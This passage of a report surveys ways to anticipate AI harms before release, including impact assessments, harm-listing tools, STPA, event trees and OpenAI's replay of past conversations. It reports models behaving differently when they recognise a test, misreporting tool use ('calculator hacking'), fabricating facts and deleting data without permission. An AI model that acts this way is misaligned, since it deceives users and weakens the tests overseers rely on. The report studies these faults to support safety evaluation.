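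### Who decides what counts as an impact

The most serious criticism of impact assessment is that the organisation defines the harms by which others will judge it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is a measure people construct to stand for a harm, not simply a harm an assessor finds. The measure may leave out much of what those affected experience.

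The housing agency could define its main impact as "wrongful loss of benefits" and count only households whose claims it ends by mistake. A household whose payments are restored after six weeks would not count, even if its landlord had evicted it in the meantime. The assessment would therefore omit the 300 households in arrears, even if all its figures were correct.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects companies to shape impact assessments to fit their existing aims, such as limiting legal liability. Bogucka and colleagues describe experiments in which students played roles in an organisation, and the design of the assessment template also influenced which risks they perceived and whom they considered responsible.

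Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected to help define impacts. Existing rules give organisations only a weak incentive to involve them. In Canada's questionnaire, consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs 62 for the deduction. The other questions are worth 67, so a department can qualify without any points for consultation. Making consultation a condition of the deduction would prevent this, although a department could still ignore what people told it.

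Outside assessors are another possible remedy. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that algorithmic impact assessments are mainly for internal use. They designed a procedure in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected communities and examine the data, model and test results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. But the researchers applied their own method, and they consider the evidence preliminary. An outside assessor paid by the agency may also hesitate to recommend that it abandon a project.

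The main reply to these criticisms is that an assessment can improve a system even if its forecasts are poor. In the benefits case, continuing to pay people during an investigation protects honest households whether 1% or 10% of them would otherwise have fallen behind on rent. The team only had to think of the harm early enough to change the plan. Participants in the study by Bogucka and colleagues said they would use the template to guide design as well as to show compliance. This is only modest support for the reply, because the researchers recorded what participants intended to do, not what they later changed.

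The reply is also weaker when a safeguard is expensive or the choice is whether to launch at all. If the agency had to give up €1.8 million to protect the affected households, the director might decide differently for 60 households than for 600, so the forecast would matter. Nor can an assessment help designers prevent a harm that nobody listed.

Selbst also defends the requirement because even imperfect assessments record what organisations considered and why they went ahead, and regulators can use that record to write better rules. An agency's mistaken forecast is useful for this purpose too, provided that the agency publishes it and later records what happened.

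## Listing possible harms: scenarios, past incidents and hazard analysis

In the benefits example, the tenants' association pointed out a harm that the project team had missed. People with a legal duty to list harms still need a way to think of them. Assessors mainly look for harms by imagining how people might use a system, looking up what went wrong with similar products, or analysing how people and software control the system. Researchers have built tools for each approach but have rarely checked the resulting lists against harms that occurred later.

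### Scenarios and harm-listing tools

In scenario writing, participants receive a description of a technology and write short stories about its effects. Researchers then sort the stories by theme. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), groups with different stakes in the news wrote about generative AI. Their stories raised new themes, and the groups foresaw different problems. The stories also suggested causes of these problems, because the characters had reasons for what they did.

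A language model can write the scenarios instead. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used one to write scenarios and then rewrite them as if a policy were in force, with the EU's AI Act as a case study. People rated both versions for severity, plausibility, magnitude and effects on vulnerable groups. Their ratings show which scenarios they found convincing, but not which events were likely.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) made the process more systematic. The user describes a planned system, and a language model suggests who might be affected. The tool builds a grid with a row for each affected group and a column for each kind of error, such as a wrong rejection or a wrong acceptance. Crowdworkers and the language model GPT-3 fill each cell by completing a sentence such as "you may be harmed because…".

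The researchers collected 4,113 answers about possible harms from five trial systems, including ones for hiring and disease diagnosis, and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not harms. In the hiring case, people and GPT-3 each listed about 11 distinct types of harm per affected group, and combining their answers gave 13.6. But the combined list used six answers per cell instead of three, so some of the gain may have come from having more answers.

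Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. At one minute per answer, reviewing the answers for an average system in the trial would take nearly 14 hours.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who are still writing a prompt for a language model. It shows them news of related past incidents and an editable tree of possible uses, affected people and harms. In the evaluation, 42 participants first listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then practised with Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a guide made from existing checklists. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

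Participants listed 2.4 more harms on average after using Farsight and 3.0 more after using the simpler version, but no more after using the guide. Seven raters judged how likely and severe the harms were, and their average ratings did not change significantly with any tool. The researchers concluded that quality had stayed the same, but the evidence for this is weak because the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

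Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked which harms people associate with different sources of bias, such as unrepresentative data. They wrote 40 short scenarios about hiring and diagnosis. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and, for each one, chose up to two harms from a fixed list. ChatGPT answered the same questions. For example, 72% of answers about job applicants assessed by a badly tested system included lost opportunities.

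The pattern of chosen harms differed clearly between biases for only one of the eight affected groups, groups of patients. Four other results passed only a lenient statistical threshold. A fixed list also can't reveal harms missing from it, and Tantalaki and colleagues had removed harms to society as a whole because they are hard to trace to particular design decisions. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) has a similar limit. It instructs a language model to describe each risk in under ten words and assign it to one of six categories, which leaves little room to explain how a harm spreads.

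All of these studies measured opinions, based on what participants wrote, chose or found useful. None followed a system after release to see which of the harms occurred. Tools based on language models may also miss the same harms as one another. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that biases in a model's training data may carry over into the text it generates, so asking the same model again may not reveal the harms it missed.

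### Learning from past incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, start from harms that have already happened. Their tool searches 2,034 recorded incidents for the ones most relevant to a new product:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads the product description and classifies eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the intended users.
2. A ranking model compares these features with those of each incident. A match on technology adds most to the score, and a match on how people interact with the product adds least. Similar wording also raises the score.
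3. The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents.
4. A language model explains how something similar could happen to the new product and suggests safeguards.

For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A simpler search based only on wording suggested a dispute about the images used to train an image generator. The chatbot leak is more useful to the wallet's designers, although it happened in a different field.

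GPT-4o chose RiskLens's recommendation over the simpler search's in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. The ranking model was trained on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the test partly measures whether the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. The researchers' own judgements matched GPT-4o's in 43 of 50 comparisons, which reduces this concern. In a separate study, 21 participants rated their risk-assessment plans more highly after using the tool, but there was no control group, so the extra time alone could explain the higher ratings.

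The researchers also tested the tool on 150 products added to the database in the 20 months after its training data ended, and it won 85.3% of those comparisons. This shows that the method still works on newer products, but not that the recommended incidents predicted what went wrong with them. Tang and colleagues could test that with data they already have, by recording the tool's recommendations for products listed before November 2024 and looking for similar failures of those products among the 1,688 incidents added since.

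One participant asked to see how a failure spreads from its origin to the damage it causes. The researchers added 13 features to the ranking model, including whether a harm spreads or stays contained. That feature had a weight indistinguishable from zero. Because the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, this means only that the feature did not help predict those ratings, and propagation may still matter.

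Past incidents can also help assessors set priorities, although people disagree about how severe they were. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently. The paper therefore ranks types of harm instead of assigning precise scores.

### Accidents as failures of control

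System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, looks for inadequate control, whereas older engineering methods usually look for a component that breaks. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts on something else, receives feedback about it, and uses its picture of the situation to decide what to do next. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part works as designed.

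Consider an online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. The analysis has four steps.

**1. Defining losses and hazards.** A *loss* is damage to something people value, such as the shop's or its customers' money. A *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, the hazards are that the agent pays a refund nobody is owed or that a customer doesn't receive one they are owed. Analysts can turn each hazard into a requirement by reversing it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI. For the shop, one requirement is that the agent never refunds more than a customer paid.

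**2. Drawing the control structure.** Managers set the refund rules and choose how to train the agent. The agent sends instructions to the payment system, which pays the customer. Feedback comes through payment confirmations, delivery records, complaints and customer ratings.

**3. Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks each instruction for four kinds of problem.

**4. Explain how each could happen.** The explanations, or *loss scenarios*, show where the shop needs a safeguard.

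| Problem | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails to act | It refuses a valid refund | The courier marked a lost parcel as delivered |
| It acts when it should not | It refunds the same order twice | The payment system confirms the first refund late, so the agent tries again |
| It acts too early or too late | It pays before the customer returns the goods | It treats a printed return label as proof of posting |
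| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps paying refunds for a product recall that has ended | Nobody removed the temporary rule |

The double refund can happen even if no part is broken. The agent retries a payment that seems to have failed, and the payment system carries out two valid instructions. Testing the agent and the payment system separately could easily miss the problem.

The same analysis can reveal a feedback loop. Suppose managers train the agent on customer ratings, and customers rate it highly when they get money back. If the managers never receive a count of mistaken refunds, each round of training may make the agent grant refunds more readily. One remedy is to check a random sample of refunds every week and report the errors to whoever approves the training.

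Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and tools that generate images from text. They found that its main steps suit AI if adjusted for features such as opaque models and complex outputs. The work took considerable effort, including monthly meetings with two specialists for eight months in the insulin case. They studied how to use the method and did not test whether it predicted later accidents.

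#### From hazards to enforceable rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, combine STPA with rules that separate software enforces before an agent's action takes effect. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and accidentally tells colleagues about the user's medical appointment. They propose four kinds of rule, which the shop could apply as follows:

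- **Block:** never refund an order twice or pay more than its price.
- **Require:** record every refund and notify the customer.
- **Allow:** refund up to €50 without approval if the courier confirms that the parcel is lost.
- **Confirm:** ask an employee to approve any other refund.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. A program searched every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none when the rules applied. This is strong evidence about the model, but they had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents. The rules also depend on accurate information. If the courier wrongly reports a parcel as lost, the shop's software will allow the refund.

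Language models can help with the analysis too, but that adds another system to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) built such a tool, applied STPA to it, and found hazards including unlogged model calls and a report released with known errors.

### Event trees and probabilities

*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which is well established in the nuclear industry, estimates how likely harmful events are and how severe their consequences would be. It can use a *fault tree* to trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an *event tree* to map what could follow an initial event, branching at each safeguard according to whether it succeeds or fails.

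Suppose four updates a year to the shop's refund agent contain a serious fault. A test before release catches 80% of them. A spending limit stops 90% of those that get through, and a daily audit catches 75% of the rest.

| What happens | Share of faulty updates | Times a year | Cost each time | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches the fault | 80% | 3.2 | €0 | €0 |
| The test misses it, and the limit stops it | 18% | 0.72 | €5,000 | €3,600 |
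| The test and limit fail, and the audit catches it | 1.5% | 0.06 | €100,000 | €6,000 |
| All three fail | 0.5% | 0.02 | €1,000,000 | €20,000 |

All three safeguards fail together only once in 50 years on average, but those failures account for about two-thirds of the expected cost. The shop might therefore gain more from a better audit than from preventing the small losses that occur most years.

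This calculation assumes that the safeguards have no shared weakness. If one faulty update in ten comes from a mistake in a policy document that the test, limit and audit all rely on, all three will miss that update, and the worst outcome will happen about once every two and a half years. An analyst can include such a common cause in an event tree only if they know about it.

The percentages are also hard to obtain for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes using bands of probability instead of single figures and including effects on society as well as technical failures. Bands show how uncertain an estimate is. If the test catches 60–90% of faults, the limit stops 80–95% of the rest and the audit catches 50–90% of what remains, the worst outcome could happen between once in 6 years and once in 500 years. That range is too wide for a shop to set its insurance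 by, but the shop would know which figures to measure first.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) covers trees and *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others. In a Bayesian network, the shared policy document could appear once and affect all three safeguards. The paper also explains how to use measurable warning signs as indirect evidence of risk, and how a developer can compare estimates with a level of risk set in advance.

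This work is at an early stage. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risks usually express uncertainty by discussing it or describing several scenarios, without giving explicit probabilities. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 research agenda, called quantitative risk assessment an important open research area.

### Loops, shared errors and cascades

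The techniques differ in how well they can represent effects that spread:

| Technique | Feedback loop | Shared error | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writing | Yes, if a writer thinks of it | Yes, if a writer thinks of it | Yes, since a story can follow one event to the next |
| Grids of groups and errors (AHA!, ECHO) | Poorly, since each cell describes one situation | Poorly, since the grid covers one system | Only within a single answer |
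| Farsight | Only if the user adds it | Only if the user adds it | Partly, as harms that lead to other harms |
| Incident transfer (RiskLens) | Only if a recorded incident shows one | Only if a recorded incident shows one | Only if a recorded incident shows one |
| STPA | Yes, through control and feedback | Only if the analysis includes the other organisations | Yes, within the system the analyst has drawn |
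| Event and fault trees | Poorly, unless the analyst repeats the tree over time | Yes, if the analyst adds the common cause | Yes, along paths the analyst has specified |

Two experiments give some evidence for these judgements. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between single and repeated errors in the types of harm that people and GPT-3 described. The wording for the two differed only slightly, for example "a post" instead of "posts", so respondents may not have noticed. In the Farsight study, more participants thought about harms leading to other harms after using the full tool. While using it, one participant realised that a biased screening tool could cost a hiring company money in the long run by turning away qualified candidates.

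STPA is the best of these methods for finding loops, but the analyst has to decide what to count as part of the system. If 30 shops rent the same refund model, an analyst studying one shop will probably treat the model's supplier as an outside party. The analyst could then miss a fault that makes all 30 shops refuse valid refunds on the same day.

### Hit rates and false alarms

The main objection to these techniques is that they make lists longer without making them better at predicting harm. Two measures would help to settle this. The *hit rate* is the share of later harms that were on the list. The *false-alarm rate*, as used here, is the share of listed harms that did not happen. If a list has 200 entries and includes 8 of the 10 harms that later occur, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 96%.

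*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) comes closest to measuring a hit rate. It compared a list of 14 concerns about the use of personal data with 36 incidents from education and employment, and 35 of the incidents matched at least one concern. This is good evidence that the list covers the subject, but the paper did not use it to predict what would happen with particular systems. Broad concerns such as "wrong inference" also fit many different incidents, and the paper did not measure false alarms.

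False alarms are hard to count fairly. A listed harm may fail to occur because the developer read the list and prevented it. Other harms are unlikely but still worth listing. If 100 listed harms each have a 1% chance of happening, about one will happen, but listing the other 99 was not a mistake. A fair test therefore needs a probability for each harm, which most harm-listing tools don't provide.

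As with impact assessments, a better test would compare the harms listed for a product at its release with later incidents. Researchers could reuse the labels of Allmendinger and colleagues, but those put all malfunctions and unsafe failures in one risk type, whatever the consequences. If matches were judged by risk type alone, the entry "the system may malfunction" would match every such incident. The test should therefore also require the cause and the affected group to match. Comparing the same incidents with a list written for a different product would show how many matches come from vague wording.

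Until someone runs such a test, the objection is largely justified. Farsight's users listed more harms, but there is no evidence that they foresaw more of the harms that would happen. The objection has less force against analyses that lead to general safeguards. A rule that blocks second refunds works whether the cause is a slow confirmation, an error by the agent or something nobody imagined. But such a rule needs a specific action to block, so it would not have helped the Turkish newspapers, because no single search result harmed them.

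## Measuring effects before release: replay, simulation and statistical forecasts

A developer that is replacing one model with another can estimate how often each possible harm will happen by giving the new model real conversations that people had with the old one and counting the faults in its replies. OpenAI announced its version of this method, *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

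### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of fault. The share of faulty replies is the forecast.
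5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

For GPT-5.4, the replay estimated 25 hateful replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 39. Impact assessments and lists of harms seldom include a number that later data could show to be wrong.

The sample left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of the models through other companies' software. The results therefore describe people chatting with ChatGPT and don't cover uses such as an insurer processing claims with software built on the same model.

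### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of hard prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumes every fault will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of fault, and the hard prompts cover nine of them.

| Comparison | Replay | Alternative |
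|---|---|---|
| Direction of large changes, three releases | 12 of 13 right | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction of all changes, three releases | 20 of 27 right | Hard prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Direction of all changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 right | Hard prompts: 7 of 9 |
| Better estimate of the rate, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 faults | Hard prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better estimate of the rate, GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 faults | No change: 9 of 20 |

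The best result, 12 of 13, covers only faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't know before release which faults those will be, so 20 of 27 is a better guide to what to expect. The researchers also made the comparison in hindsight for two of the three releases. On GPT-5.4, where they had not seen the outcomes, the two methods predicted the direction of change equally well overall, although the replay got all four large changes right and the hard prompts got two. Across all three releases, the hard prompts missed six large changes, three of them on extremist content, where the test could not register a change because no model had failed it.

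The replay was not significantly more accurate overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66, against a conventional threshold of 0.05). It gave the better estimate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. So when a replay forecasts a change, a developer can't easily tell whether the model has changed or the replay is wrong.

However, the overall score depends mostly on a few common faults. False claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the replay's forecast was 198. Fabricated facts, which the model presented as true although its own reasoning contradicted them, occurred 322 times per 100,000, and the replay's forecast was only 127. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the replay ahead on average.

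The researchers filed their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they corrected an error in the figures for hard prompts. The final comparison favours the replay over hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation. The forecasts filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

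OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be between about 7 and 15, which is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

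Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can reveal faults nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have found it before that release. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about how many rarer faults the search would miss.

To trace the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The users' requests were the same, so any gap between replay and reality had to come from the artificial setting. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers have more control over how realistic a replay is than over what users ask. But the four models served similar purposes, and Williams and colleagues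 warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities, when people might make requests that no old conversation contains.

Later releases have added less to the track record than they could have. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.4 conversations. But by the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts of misconduct. It could have avoided this by keeping the old simulation running until the check was complete.

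### Why models recognise tests

An ordinary test gives a poor forecast if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and tasks and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also counted how often the model's original reasoning had considered how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
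|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests of misconduct | 99.99–100% | 62–76% |
| Tests of ability, such as coding and mathematics | 98.9–100% | 0.8–29% |

Most of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

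Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it misbehaves in 0.955% of real conversations overall. A replay gives the same figure if the model classifies 5% of the replayed conversations as tests. An ordinary test, which the model nearly always recognises, gives about 0.1%, so the developer would expect about a tenth of the harm that occurs after release. Adding more ordinary test questions would not reduce this underestimate.

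The classification figures measure how well a model can identify a test when asked, which doesn't establish that it was reacting to a test at the time. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a test of its alignment in 27% of one group of misconduct tests and 1.2% of another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A suspicion that the model didn't mention could also affect its behaviour, but counting mentions can't measure that.

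Outside evaluators have already had to discount their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

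The UK's AI Security Institute is trying to find out which cues let models recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers take tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and rerun them in a test environment. If a model identifies the rerun tasks as tests but not the original ones, the cue is probably in the environment, not the task.

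### Replaying work that uses tools

A developer can replay a chat from its text alone, but a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model supply the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. A judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not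 tell the runs apart.

At least one forecast of this kind seems to have come true. OpenAI predicted from a replay that GPT-5.6 would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of GPT-5.6, it found an increase similar to the one predicted. The replay drew partly on tasks that staff had given to an early version of GPT-5.6, so this forecast was easier than one based entirely on use of the old model.

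Newer models may recognise these replays more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 34 severe unwanted actions and Sol took 73. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still took about 57% fewer severe actions, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. Astra's reasoning is also less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct, and the graders rely on that reasoning to recognise many faults.

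### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's method because recent ChatGPT conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT.

In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could learn something from such forecasts, but not enough to overrule a developer with better data.

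WildChat is least useful for assessing agents. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely related to agents' work than for the others. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial tests of serious misconduct, for the 11 models included in both. They point out that both methods may mainly detect ordinary failings, such as complying too readily, so the match doesn't establish that chat data can predict rare and serious misconduct.

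### What a sample without failures can rule out

Suppose each reply fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after *n* replies without a failure, any failure rate up to about 3/*n* is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

| Replies tested, with no failures | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
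|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a million replies without a failure would still allow 7,500 failures a day.

The limits are looser in practice. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new kind of fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. Those assumptions raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 20/*n*, which is 29,000 cases in a billion for 700,000 conversations. If a grader misses half of all failures, the 3/*n* limit doubles.

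Developers can learn more from a sample by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of use. A developer that tests 100,000 of these and finds no failures can put an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the rate among them, and 3 in 10 million on the rate across all use. For a billion uses, the limit is 300 failures, compared with 30,000 if the same number of test conversations had been drawn from all use. The calculation is valid only if the developer is right about where the failure occurs, since the sample includes no conversations from the other 99% of use.

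### Effects on people and institutions

Replaying single replies shows what a model writes, but not what people do in response. If OpenAI had graded replies for flattery, a replay could have measured how often the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, but not whether weeks of flattery made those users more dependent or how their ratings would shape the next model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they were forecasting faults in replies rather than changes in users. The *Singapore Consensus* describes forecasting AI's effects on society as both one of the most central goals of risk assessment and very challenging.

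#### Estimating feedback from existing records

Analysts can sometimes use existing records to estimate how strongly a prediction affects its own outcome. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and the deployed model's prediction about that person. An analyst can then enter a new model's predictions into this second model to estimate what outcomes the new model would cause before deploying it.

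The difficulty is that a prediction usually depends entirely on the person's characteristics. Suppose a bank forecasts a 20% risk of default for every low-income customer and 5% for every high-income customer, and the two groups default at those rates. The records can't show how much of the gap comes from income and how much from the higher interest that the forecast led to. To separate them, the bank must have recorded its predictions, and one of these conditions must also hold:

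- **Random variation in the predictions.** Suppose similar customers received forecasts of 10% or 14% by chance, and 15% and 17% of them defaulted. Four extra points of forecast added two points of default, so the feedback strength *a* from the earlier bank example is 0.5.
- **A deployed model more complicated than the real relationship.** If the true risk falls in a straight line as income rises but the bank's predictions follow a curve, a matching curve in the default rate must come from the predictions.
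- **Predictions that come in steps.** If the bank labels customers only as high or low risk, those just either side of the cutoff are nearly alike. A jump in defaults at the cutoff shows the effect of the label.

Without random variation, the analyst must also assume that the effects of the characteristics and the prediction add together. If they don't, a jump at the cutoff measures the prediction's effect only for customers near the cutoff.

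Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on US census data with added feedback of known strength. When one of the three conditions held, the method predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as a model trained directly on those outcomes. When none held, using the recorded predictions gave worse results than ignoring them. Errors also grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

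These tests support the mathematics but don't show how often real feedback meets the conditions. Lending regulations, for instance, make it difficult to assign interest rates at random. The method also assumes that predictions leave people's characteristics unchanged and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. These assumptions exclude many of the effects this report covers. For example, a police patrol sent to one district is unavailable to another, and a navigation app's advice to one driver changes the traffic for other drivers.

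#### Running a feedback loop forward

Once an analyst has an estimate of the feedback, a computer can repeat the cycle of prediction, reaction and retraining for as many rounds as the analyst wants. Small errors in the estimate can then become very large. In the bank example, where the default rate is 10 + *a*θ per cent and the first prediction is 10%, the results are:

| Feedback strength *a* | Default rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
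|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 100% |

An analyst who estimates 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will be wrong by 1 point after the first round, 5 after the third and 50 in the long run. A real bank would stop lending long before every customer defaulted, so the long-run figure also depends on when the bank is assumed to stop.

Such simulations are more useful for identifying which conditions lead to problems than for predicting when problems will occur. A developer could run one for every plausible value of *a*, then see which value best fits the data from the first few rounds after release. By the third round, the forecasts for 0.8 and 0.9 differ enough to tell apart in a large enough group of customers, and most of the possible harm has not yet happened.

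#### Simulated populations

Some effects depend on people influencing one another. Researchers can study these effects before release by building a population of AI agents, each a language model instructed to act as a particular person. The agents can use a new system, talk to one another and react over many simulated weeks. The results are useful only if the agents behave enough like people.

Some of the most favourable evidence for simulation comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, creating an agent that answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The agents were less accurate in economic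 games, in which people decide how to share or risk money.

Language models can also predict average reactions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85. It was just as high for unpublished experiments, so the model was not simply repeating results from its training data.

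In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups as Americans of various backgrounds would. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but individual ratings varied less than they did in the survey. The ratings also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or repeated the exercise months later.

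Too little variation among simulated users seriously weakens forecasts of unintended effects, because these effects often fall on unusual people. If one user in 200 becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot, a simulation in which every agent reacts like the average user will show no dependence, however many agents the researchers add. Agents that run on the same model can also share its errors, as employers that use the same screening software do.

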